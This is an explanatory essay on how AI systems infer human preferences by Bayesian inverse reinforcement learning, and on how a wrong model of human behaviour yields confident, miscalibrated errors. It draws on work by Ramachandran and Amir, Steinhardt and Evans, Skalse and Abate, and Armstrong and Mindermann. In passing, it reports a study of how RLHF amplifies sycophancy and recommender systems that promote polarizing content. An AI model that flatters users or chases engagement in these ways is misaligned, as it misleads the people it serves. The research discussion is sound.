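# Keeping an AI's uncertainty about human preferences calibrated when its model of people is wrong

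## How a machine infers preferences and states its confidence

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from evidence such as their actions, choices, ratings or corrections, instead of having a programmer specify the goal in full. Researchers pursue it because written goals leave things out. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of online recommendation systems, which were designed to find content that people would interact with. They did this well, partly by promoting polarizing and addictive material. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine should instead start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as its main source of information about them.

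The best-developed form of the idea is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores how good each state or action is, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Engineers have used it for route planning in Google Maps and for self-driving vehicles. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most of these large applications produce a single best-fitting reward function with no indication of how far to trust it. This is a serious omission because the reward function is a latent variable, meaning that it can only be inferred, never observed, so nobody can later check the inferred function against the true one.

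### Inference by Bayes' rule

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a set of probabilities. Their method begins with a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before any behaviour comes in. It adds a human model, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, and this supplies the likelihood: how probable the observed actions would be if a given reward function were the person's own. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probabilities after the data:

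P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Here R is a reward function and D is the record of what the person did in which situation. The denominator is the same for every R, so it doesn't affect how the candidates compare, but the prior does. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior for a designer who knows nothing, a prior concentrated near zero when most states hardly matter, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few goal states and many worthless ones. They also prove that planning for the average reward under the posterior minimizes the expected loss, so a distorted posterior directly distorts what the system does.

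Hadfield-Menell calls the prior and the human model together a "population model". They are an assumption about what people in general want and how they act on it. In the basic scheme, the data change the probabilities of the reward functions but not the human model.

That model is nearly always Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. It assumes that a person chooses an option c with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

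P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options open to the person. β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best option. Between these extremes, the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the person makes it. For tasks with many steps, researchers replace r(c) with the Q-value, which is the total reward expected from taking an action now and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted.

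With only two options the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and now the standard way to train reward models, the networks that learn from human comparisons to score an AI's outputs. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If β is 1 and A is worth 2 more than B, the person chooses A 88% of the time. The 88% is the predicted chance that the person chooses A if the scores are correct. It doesn't measure confidence in the scores themselves, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a reward model that outputs a single score per answer gives no measure of uncertainty about that score.

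Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula as the least committal assumption (the one with maximum entropy) about someone whose choices fall, on average, a fixed amount short of the best. They also apply it to acts such as switching a robot off. The person could have left the robot alone, so the learner can treat the act as a choice of stopping over whatever the robot was about to do. But the learner has to guess which options the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues accept that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the formula itself because people depart from the best choice systematically, not just randomly. Framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of small and large probabilities all push people's choices in a consistent direction.

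### A case where the model is right

Suppose a person picks the option they prefer 80% of the time, and the learner has this figure right. The learner starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person prefers A and that they prefer B. In ten trials, the person chooses A eight times and B twice.

A person chooses A with probability 0.8 if they prefer A and 0.2 if they prefer B, so each choice of A multiplies the odds that they prefer A by 4, and each choice of B divides those odds by 4. Eight choices of A and two of B give odds of 4^6 to 1, or 4,096 to 1. That is a probability of about 99.98% that the person prefers A.

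The ten choices justify exactly this much certainty. In a large crowd where half prefer A, half prefer B, and all choose with the same 80% reliability, about one in 4,097 of those who choose A eight times out of ten will prefer B.

Those odds, though, depend heavily on the assumed 80% reliability. If the person's real reliability were 70%, the same ten choices would support odds of about 161 to 1. A learner that assumed 80% would still name the right option, but it would state odds about 25 times too high. Ten choices are far too few to tell whether a person is 70% or 80% reliable.

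### What can be checked and what cannot

The learner in this example is 99.98% confident that the person prefers A, but 80% confident that the person will choose A next time.

A researcher can test the learner's forecasts of the next choice without knowing what the person really wants. Predictive calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies for observable events. To measure it, the researcher withholds some choices during learning, collects all the predictions of those choices to which the learner gave a probability of 80%, and checks how often they were right. The forecasts are calibrated if about 80% were right and the other probability levels match in the same way.

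Coverage is the corresponding measure for the hidden quantity. It is how often a stated range contains the true value, so a learner's 90% intervals for a reward should contain the true reward nine times in ten. Checking this requires the true reward, but the held-out data contain only more choices. A second learner might have the reverse of the first learner's human model, assuming that people pick the option they like *less* 80% of the time. From the same ten choices, it concludes at 4,096 to 1 that the person prefers B, and it also predicts an 80% probability that the person will choose A next time. The two learners score identically on every test that uses further choices of this kind, yet one of them is almost certain of a falsehood. The second human model is absurd, but we know that from our prior knowledge of people.

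Researchers can measure coverage in simulation because they set the true reward themselves. Bajgar and colleagues did this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of 64 squares each. They gave every square a reward, generated five short demonstrations from a simulated expert who followed the Boltzmann rule, and measured how often each method's 90% intervals contained the true reward. A slow reference sampling method reached 88.8%, and their own faster approximation reached 90.1%. AVRIL, an older fast method, reached 52.1%, even though the researchers had tuned one of its settings in its favour. They attribute its low coverage to the way it ties rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, which removes much of the spread that the posterior should have.

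AVRIL failed less severely on behaviour, where its 90% intervals for the expert's action probabilities contained the true value 72.7% of the time. In this case, checking behaviour alone would have understated the problem. The simulated expert also followed the rule that the learners assumed, so the experiment tests only whether a method computes the posterior properly. It included no people, and a method could pass it perfectly and still be wrong about them.

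For the video games in the same paper, Bajgar and colleagues report how much probability each method gave to expert actions it had not seen. In two simpler control tasks, they take a high probability to suggest a better posterior. This inference is reasonable when the model of the demonstrator is known to be right, as it was for the Boltzmann experts in the games, but it would need separate justification for human demonstrators.

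### Three ways to be wrong

Even a flawless computation can leave a learner with wrong conclusions about a person, and the remedy depends on the cause.

One cause of uncertainty is too little data. In the grid worlds, the five demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, so the posterior had to stay wide about the rest. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward, the truly best route scored only 64 when judged by the reference posterior, while the route planned from that posterior's average scored 112. The best route crossed squares that no demonstration had reached, and the learner could not rule out that they were harmful. More demonstrations fix this. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) relies on the standard result that the average of the posterior converges on the truth as data accumulate, provided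 that the prior gave the truth some weight. Its proof also assumes that the human model is correct.

Sometimes a learner cannot identify an expert's rewards from one setting, however much behaviour it observes there. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small world in which an expert keeps returning to one state, from which chance either brings the expert back or moves them to one of two others. A high reward at the first state would explain the behaviour, but so would a high reward at either of the others, since the first state is the way to reach them. If the expert never errs, watching more rounds leaves the probabilities of the three explanations where the prior put them. To tell the explanations apart, the learner needs to see the expert in a different setting, where the three rewards would lead to different actions.

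The third cause is misspecification, where none of the possibilities the learner considers matches how the data arise. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes people have full knowledge of their situation cannot treat the trip as a mistake, so it may infer that the person wanted a walk when they wanted a drink. A sound posterior stays wide when data are scarce or ambiguous, but under misspecification, more trips of the same kind can make the learner increasingly confident in the wrong answer.

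*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) argues that if the Boltzmann rule fails to explain what people do when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. "Impossible" seems too strong, since the learner that mistook a 70% chooser for an 80% one still named the right option. But the argument does suggest a useful test. In a game or a paid task, where the experimenter sets the reward, researchers can check the human model's predictions against what people do. It remains unclear how far a model that passes this test can be trusted to infer preferences that nobody has set.

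### What would count as the true preference

Coverage requires a true value for the interval to contain, and there is no agreement on what that value is. Revealed preference economists hold that a person's preferences can be inferred from their choices. In the strictest version of this view, the preference is the pattern of choice, so the 4,096 to 1 in the example means little more than that the person would keep choosing A most of the time. Further trials could settle whether they would. The rest of the pattern, the choices the person would make among options nobody has offered them, remains unobserved.

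The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation in the person's mind. Choices and spoken reports are then both evidence of the preference, and both can mislead. The traveller at the closed cafe fits this view easily, because the traveller wanted a drink however the trip looked from outside. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects the choice between defining preferences as behaviour and defining them as mental states, and argues that they are dispositions that depend on beliefs. A machine learning a person's preferences then has a second hidden quantity to infer, the person's beliefs, because the same disposition leads to different acts in someone who knows the opening hours and someone who does not.

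A more demanding standard is what the person would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward this standard, recommending models that link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed. The target is then a judgment the person may never make. An experimenter can give people more time and more facts and see whether their answers change, but nothing marks the reflection as complete.

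Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to decide. If that is right, there may be no settled preference for the learner to discover before it asks, and how it asks can affect what it finds. The learner would instead have to infer the reasons and values. They add that some preferences are incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom, and may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. A learner that gives every option a single number cannot represent this. It will report a small difference or a tie, perhaps with a narrow interval, even though there is no true value for the interval to contain.

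## How a wrong model of people produces confident mistakes

Suppose a person has a settled preference for B over A but, out of habit, picks A in 30 of 50 trials. A learner that doesn't account for habit will conclude that the person prefers A. As trials accumulate, it will become more confident in this mistake, so its calibration will get worse.

### A habit mistaken for a preference

The learner from the earlier ten-trial example starts with even odds and assumes that people pick the option they prefer 80% of the time. Each choice again shifts the odds by a factor of 4, and a choice of B cancels a choice of A, so only the surplus of A over B matters. The surplus here is 10, so the odds that the person prefers A are 4^10, or about a million to one.

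This learner's forecasts do reveal that its model is wrong. It is almost certain that the person prefers A, so it predicts A with a probability of 80%, but the person picks A 60% of the time. In 50 trials, it would expect about 40 choices of A, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The actual count of 30 is 3.5 standard deviations lower.

The natural repair is to lower the assumed accuracy to 60%, which matches the data. Each choice now multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, and the odds for A fall to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The learner's predictions are calibrated, since it gives A about a 60% chance and the person picks A about 60% of the time. But it still has the preference backwards, and checking its forecasts against new choices of the same kind would not reveal the error. If the person keeps up the habit and picks A in 300 of 500 trials, the surplus of A choices grows to 100 and the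 odds to 1.5^100, about 4 × 10^17 to 1.

The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it compares only two explanations. Either the person prefers A and picks it 60% of the time, or they prefer B and pick B 60% of the time. The data favour the first. The learner leaves out the true explanation, that the person prefers B but picks it only 40% of the time. That explanation predicts the choices exactly as well as the first, so if the learner had included it, the odds between those two would have stayed where the prior put them.

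A human model can leave out more than habit. Steinhardt and Evans describe a learner that wrongly believes a person can take some action and, seeing that they never do, infers that they must dislike it. They also imagine someone who keeps forgetting their laptop passwords and has to reset them. A learner with no model of forgetting might infer that the person intends to reset passwords, and each new reset would seem to confirm this.

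### Where belief settles when every hypothesis is wrong

Misspecification is normal. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a set of online notes, says we should think our models are right in very few situations. Statisticians have therefore long wanted to know what Bayesian learning does when the model is wrong.

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but otherwise it may contain more than one hypothesis, and its contents depend on the model, the hypotheses the prior allows and how the data really arise.

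Later authors describe this set as the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data. If q gives the real frequencies of the possible observations and p gives the frequencies that a hypothesis predicts, the divergence is

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It is zero when the prediction matches the real frequencies exactly, and it is large when the hypothesis gives a low probability to things that happen often.

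In the habit example, the real frequencies are 60% A and 40% B. For the learner that assumes 80% accuracy, the hypothesis "prefers A" has a divergence of 0.105 (using natural logarithms) and "prefers B" has a divergence of 0.382. Neither fits, but "prefers A" is closer, so the logarithm of the odds in its favor grows by the difference, 0.277, per trial on average. Over 50 trials this adds up to 13.9, which is again odds of about a million to one. For the learner that assumes 60%, the divergences are 0 and 0.081. It also grows more confident in "prefers A", but more slowly, because its two hypotheses make more similar predictions.

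Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) show in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* why this measure of distance matters. The log-likelihood of a data set is minus the number of observations times the divergence from the observed frequencies, plus a term that is the same for every hypothesis, so minimizing the divergence maximizes the likelihood. They also prove that, under a mild condition on the prior, hypotheses that fit the observed frequencies worse than the best one by more than a fixed margin lose probability exponentially fast as observations accumulate.

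Bayes' rule favors hypotheses by relative fit, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so the least bad hypothesis gets nearly all the probability even when every hypothesis is bad. The closest hypothesis can even have the person's preference exactly reversed, because the divergence measures the distance between distributions of choices, not the distance between a hypothesis and what the person wants. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that even in models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior still concentrates near the points of smallest divergence that the prior allows.

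When two wrong hypotheses fit equally well, the posterior may never settle, as in an example Berk gives. Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B and picks each half the time, but the learner assumes that the person prefers one and picks it 80% of the time. After 100 choices, one option will lead the other by about 8 on average, and a lead of 8 gives odds of 4^8, or 65,536 to 1, that the person prefers it. With more choices, the lead tends to grow but occasionally switches to the other option. The learner will therefore be nearly certain of one preference for a long time and eventually nearly certain of the other, even though the person has neither.

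Reward models trained on human comparisons can be misleading even with unlimited data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible answers, a, b, c and d, in which people's preferences run in a circle: b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. People favour a and b over c and d, based on the average log-odds of the comparisons between the two pairs, but the best-fitting scores give a and b a lower average than c and d.

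However, the reversal depends on which average one takes. If answers come up as often as the paper's base distribution specifies, a and b win only 48% of the comparisons with c and d, so the fitted scores agree with the plain win rate. The example was built to prove that the best-fitting scores can contradict a reasonable summary of people's preferences, and it does, but it doesn't show how often real comparison data behave this way.

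### Intervals that narrow around the wrong value

A learner that estimates how much better one option is than another usually reports a range. A credible set is a range to which the posterior gives a stated probability, such as 95%. When the model is correct and data are plentiful, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem guarantees that, under standard conditions, 95% credible sets have about 95% coverage. Designers who treat a posterior as a measure of reliability rely on something like this guarantee.

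*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes how the posterior behaves when the model is wrong. The posterior still approaches a bell curve that narrows as data accumulate, centred on a good estimate of the parameter value with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. But the curve's width depends on what the model assumes about the data, while the actual scatter of the estimate depends on how the data really vary. The credible set may therefore be too narrow or too wide, even if it only has to contain the value with the smallest divergence.

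In their example, a learner estimates an average and assumes that observations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The observations could be a person's repeated ratings of the same meal. If the real standard deviation is 3, the 95% interval is a third as wide as it should be and contains the true average only 49% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the true average. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the interval and the scatter of the estimate shrink at the same rate. Depending on the real standard deviation, the probability that the interval contains the true average can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

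Unlike the meal ratings, the choices in the habit example centre the learner's estimate on the wrong value. Suppose the learner uses the Bradley-Terry model with β set to 1 to estimate how much more A is worth to the person than B. A choice rate of 60% for A corresponds to a difference of about 0.41. After 50 trials, the learner's 95% interval runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.97, which still allows for B being slightly better. After 500 trials at the same rate it runs from 0.23 to 0.58, and after 5,000 from 0.35 to 0.46. If the true difference is −0.1, only the first interval contains it.

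If the trials are independent, these intervals have the correct width for the closest value. With more data they narrow around that value, so the probability that they contain the person's real preference falls towards zero. If the habit also makes choices come in runs, 500 trials carry less information than 500 independent trials would, so the intervals will be too narrow as well as in the wrong place.

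### Good predictions from a wrong hidden variable

Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that machine learning is very good at predicting signals it can observe, but that this success does not carry over to variables it never observes. His simplest illustration is a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best straight line through the stretch from x = 0 to x = 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line through the stretch from x = 2 to x = 3 has a slope of 5. With enough data, a learner can estimate either slope to many decimal places, but the estimate applies only to the stretch the data came from, and the line will predict badly elsewhere.

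Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model has too little data for its complexity and noise drives the estimate. More data cures overfitting, but here there is already plenty, and a larger sample from the same stretch would only pin down the same slope more precisely.

In the straight-line example, there is no true slope to get wrong. Preferences are harder because a person may have a real utility, meaning the value they place on an option, even if the learner's model of them is false. Steinhardt considers an economist who records the price, quantity and attributes of drinks and which drink each customer buys. The economist treats the customer's utility as a hidden step between those features and the purchase. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but nobody recorded the temperature.

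The fitted model can compensate for the gap in several ways. It may attribute the effect of warm weather to a recorded feature that coincides with it. If the shop ran its discounts in July, for instance, customers may appear to love discounts. The model may instead become less certain about utilities in general, which is the desirable result. Or it may move the utilities of the drinks closer together, so that chance accounts for more of the choices, and customers with strong preferences that depend on the weather look like customers who hardly care. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all of these in practice, along with systematic errors about what people want.

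Any of these versions might forecast next week's sales well enough, but they wouldn't help a shopkeeper decide what to stock in a heatwave or what to offer once the discounts ended. Steinhardt gives timber auctions as a higher-stakes example, because the designers need to know what the timber is worth to bidders to predict how they would bid under different rules. He adds that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one, and proposes judging such variables by their predictions across many hypothetical settings.

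### A deadline and a distant goal

Steinhardt and Evans show how this happens over time by simulating Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for a utility of -1, or waits, for a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, less a tiny amount that rises with each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day to work. The learner has to infer R, which is how much she cares about finishing.

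Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models of human behavior to the same observations. The "Optimal" model assumes that Alice plans perfectly apart from random noise, the level of which is estimated from the observations. The "Possibly Discounting" model allows for both this kind of planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives immediate burdens and rewards far more weight than those even slightly further off. For such a person, starting a task tomorrow can look better than starting it today on every day until the deadline.

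After Alice has put off the task for six days, the "Optimal" model, which assumes she plans perfectly, is very confident that the reward R is smaller than the cost of the work, meaning she doesn't care about the task. Delay gains nothing, so a perfect planner would do the work on the first day or never. When Alice does it on day nine, the model can explain the whole sequence only as very erratic behaviour, and its average estimate of R jumps back to about where it was before day one. The "Possibly Discounting" model never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

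The "Optimal" model could learn how noisy Alice is, unlike the learners in the habit example, but this did not protect it. Checking its forecasts on day six would not have helped either, because Alice had waited every day, just as someone who doesn't care about the task would. An assistant that acted on the inference then might have cleared the paper from her calendar. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models. Their simulation shows how the error comes about, but it can't show how common it is, because they made Alice a procrastinator and gave one of the learners the right explanation for her.

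Alice's last day at least forces the model to revise its belief. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly, and a model that has the goal and everything else right will predict 100%. But suppose a third model has the right goal and a small error elsewhere, such as in which days the person takes off, and predicts only 98% correctly. Training that rewards accuracy will then select the first model over the third, even though the first is wrong about what the person wants. If a shortcut to the goal later opens up, the first model will predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

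One reply is that real behaviour is more detailed than this. People study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure, and a model that knows about the exam should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but warn that a similar argument has failed before. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built around such trees predicted the next word worse than models that used only the preceding words. The trees mattered mainly in rare sentences, which contributed little to the score. A person's long-term goals might likewise matter mainly on a few decisive days, which have little effect on average accuracy.

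### Would a capable learner drop the bad model?

A reader commenting on Steinhardt's essay objects that all of this underrates the learner. The reader argues that a system capable of learning human values would have to be capable of scientific research. If it were fitting a straight line to data that obviously follow a curve, it would try other models until it found one that appeared to be right.

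A result in economics supports this. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a decision maker who holds one model at a time and compares it with a rival. The decision maker switches when the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the rival divided by their probability under the current model, exceeds a fixed threshold. Ba proves that, however high the threshold, the decision maker eventually abandons a model whose predictions remain less accurate than the rival's.

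The learner that assumed 80% accuracy is an example. If it is given the 60% model as an alternative, the data after 50 trials are about 190 times more probable under the 60% model. With a threshold of 100, the learner would switch to this better-fitting model, consistent with the objection. But under the 60% model, the odds go on to reach 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favor of the wrong preference.

Suppose the learner is now offered the true model, in which the person prefers B but picks A 60% of the time out of habit. After any number of trials, the data are at most twice as probable under the true model as under the 60% model. The factor of 2 arises only because the 60% model splits its initial belief evenly between two preferences, while the true model makes a single prediction from the start. A learner with any threshold above 2 will never switch. This is a small instance of Ba's main result, which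 is that a wrong model can survive unlimited data, even against the true model, if some of its hypotheses predict what the decision maker observes and its prior gives them a weight of more than 1 divided by the threshold. Lowering the threshold has a drawback, because a learner that switches easily can also abandon a correct model after a run of misleading data.

A learner could instead keep both models and average over them. It would stay as unsure about the habit as it was at the start, which is far better than being sure of something false. But this only works if someone, or the learner itself, has thought of the habit and given it a reasonable prior probability.

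The learner's own actions can also hide a misfit. In Ba's framework, a surviving model has to be right only about the outcomes of actions the decision maker keeps taking. It can be wrong about all the others, so the decision maker may keep choosing badly. An assistant that is sure its user prefers A may stop offering B and then see only how the user responds to A. Ba writes about people, who may not switch models the way a machine would, but the problem arises for any learner whose beliefs affect what it observes. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews theory on this kind of learning.

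Researchers do build richer models of behaviour, and these predict better. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) inferred what language models value from how they played three games about shared resources and collective risk. They warn that assuming perfect planning can cause decision errors to be mistaken for preferences. Their model therefore estimates preferences together with short-sightedness, random lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier actions, much like the habit in the example. It predicted unseen choices better than simpler versions did, and a model fitted to one game kept some of its predictive value in the others.

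That last test is harder to pass than predicting more choices in the same game, because a habit particular to one game is unlikely to help in another. Abels and colleagues could also compare the estimated preferences with the 24 different sets of priorities they had instructed the language models to adopt. The estimates broadly followed those instructions but diverged on particular priorities, models and games. A divergence could mean that the estimate was wrong or that the language model hadn't adopted its assigned priorities, and better prediction alone doesn't show which. Researchers studying people would have no such instructions to compare the estimates with.

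The learner is therefore likely to detect a misfit when the wrong model's predictions differ from those of a rival model it can consider, in situations it will actually observe, and often enough to affect its score. The 80% learner met all three conditions. For the 60% learner, the true model makes the same predictions as the wrong one, and in the 99-day case the predictions differ on one day in a hundred.

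Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, whose values might not be clear even from a much wider range of observations. Bob would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a great many situations, including ones that have never occurred. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen hypothetical situations. People who doubt that Bob values smoking are drawing on what they know about addiction, and a learner would need to get that knowledge from somewhere other than a record of what Bob does.

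## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Bob's case raises the question of how much a learner could work out about someone's preferences from unlimited data. Even if it had watched a person long enough to predict their every action, several reward functions would usually explain the behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable in this situation, because the data rule out many candidates but leave more than one.

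### Ambiguity that matters only when something changes

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change how a person's options rank. Neither does adding the same constant to every reward, at least in a task whose length doesn't depend on what the person does. For Skalse and Abate, the ambiguity is harmless if the remaining candidate reward functions would all lead to the same plan, because the learner can then use any of them.

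For people who follow the Boltzmann rule with a known β, they prove that behaviour leaves the reward function open in exactly two ways. One is potential shaping, which moves reward from one moment to another:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the person's situation, a is the action and s′ is the next situation. The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. In effect, the person gains extra reward on entering a situation and loses it again on leaving.

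A person with a γ of 0.7 accepts a reward of 8 today over a reward of 10 tomorrow, because 10 tomorrow counts as only 7. With a Φ of 10 on the situation of having waited, the same choice also fits a person who would get 7 from the waiting itself and nothing the next day. No choice the person makes at this discount rate can separate the two accounts, but they lead to different advice if an adviser plans for the person more patiently, with a γ of 0.9. The person should wait if there really is a reward of 10 tomorrow, since it is now worth 9, but should still take the 8 if the waiting itself is worth 7.

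The other freedom arises because choices depend on average rewards. Suppose a passenger takes a bus that is on time nine times out of ten. If arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth −10, the bus is worth 8 on average. It is also worth 8 if arriving on time is worth 5 and arriving late is worth 35. Both accounts predict the same choices while the bus stays this punctual. If it starts to run late half the time, its average value falls to 0 on the first account and rises to 20 on the second, so the passenger should switch to a walk worth 6 only if the first account is right.

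Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all possible policies (rules for how to act in each situation) in the same order exactly when some combination of these two changes and rescaling turns one into the other. The ambiguity is therefore harmless in the environment where the learner watched the person. A person who never errs reveals less than one who follows the Boltzmann rule, because flawless behaviour shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Under the Boltzmann rule, how often the person makes a mistake is evidence of how bad it is.

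The guarantee disappears in a new environment. If the probabilities of what follows an action differ even slightly in one situation, the remaining candidates include some that are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that the person's actions affect what happens. A tiny change can matter this much because nothing in the data limits how extreme the candidates are. For example, arriving late could be worth 10,000 to the passenger if arriving on time were worth about −1,102, since the average would still be 8. If the chance of lateness then rose from 10% to 11%, the value of the bus would rise to about 119.

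This is a worst case, and a prior that treats such extreme values as unlikely would guard against it. Observing behaviour in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity, according to earlier work cited by Skalse and Abate. For example, a learner that watched the passenger after the bus became unreliable would soon drop one of the accounts above.

### One drive home, five explanations

More environments help in these cases because the learner already knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) remove that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They also assume the learner knows the person's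 policy and environment perfectly, so it has nothing left to observe. It must find the pair that produced the policy.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits the person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs whatever the person does.

Imagine a driver who takes the main road home every weekday. It takes 20 minutes from Monday to Thursday, but on Fridays roadworks stretch it to 60. The back road always takes 30. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives at least these five explanations of the driver's behaviour:

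| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What would suit the driver best |
|---|---|---|
| To get home quickly | Takes the road they expect to suit them best, but forgets the roadworks | Back road on Fridays only |
| To get home slowly | Takes the road they expect to suit them least, but forgets the roadworks | Back road every day except Friday |
| To do exactly what they do | Takes the action they want most | Main road every day |
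| To avoid doing what they do | Takes the action they want least | Back road every day |
| Nothing | Acts this way regardless of what they want | Any road |

All five predict the main road on all five days. The driver who wants to get home slowly has a reward and a planner that are both opposite in sign to those of the driver in a hurry, and the two reversals cancel out. On this account, the driver fails to get home slowly from Monday to Thursday and succeeds on Friday by accident.

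An experiment can rule out some explanations of the driver's choice, but not all of them. Suppose someone reminds the driver about the roadworks on Friday morning, and the driver takes the back road. This rules out a driver who simply likes the main road, but it fits a driver in a hurry. It also fits the reversed driver, who wants a slow trip but always does what they want least, and so takes the road they now expect to be quicker. And it fits the driver who wants "to do exactly what they do", because that driver wants to take the back road after a reminder and the main road otherwise. Asking the driver doesn't help either, because an answer is one more action, and the reversed driver would say that they wanted to get home quickly.

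The cost of choosing the wrong explanation can be large. Regret is the value that a plan loses compared with the best plan under the person's true reward function. In the driver's week, the shortest possible total is 110 minutes and the longest is 180. An assistant that chose a total of T minutes would cost a driver in a hurry T − 110 minutes and a driver who wants to be slow 180 − T. These always add up to 70, so whatever the assistant does, it risks a regret of at least 35. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Everitt and colleagues:

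max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The left side is the most that the chosen policy π could lose, and the right side is half the most that any policy could lose. The example shows why the factor is a half. Whenever R is a candidate, so is −R, and a policy that does well on one does badly on the other. The bound concerns the worst case, so a designer can't use it to estimate an assistant's expected loss.

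### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is unusual because a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. That preference does solve many other problems that look hopeless in the same way. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists can still choose among them by favouring simple ones.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code will turn the policy into any of the last three explanations in the table. For "to do exactly what they do", the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to everything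 else. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. The reversed pair only adds two minus signs to the reasonable one, so those two are about equally complex.

The word "about" allows for a constant difference that depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right answer is the single symbol 0, so the theorems apply only to languages that can express these basic steps briefly. Even a small constant can matter to a Bayesian. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit of program length, a ten-bit difference between the reasonable pair and its reversal would give odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the choice of language, not the person's behaviour, would determine which of the two was favoured.

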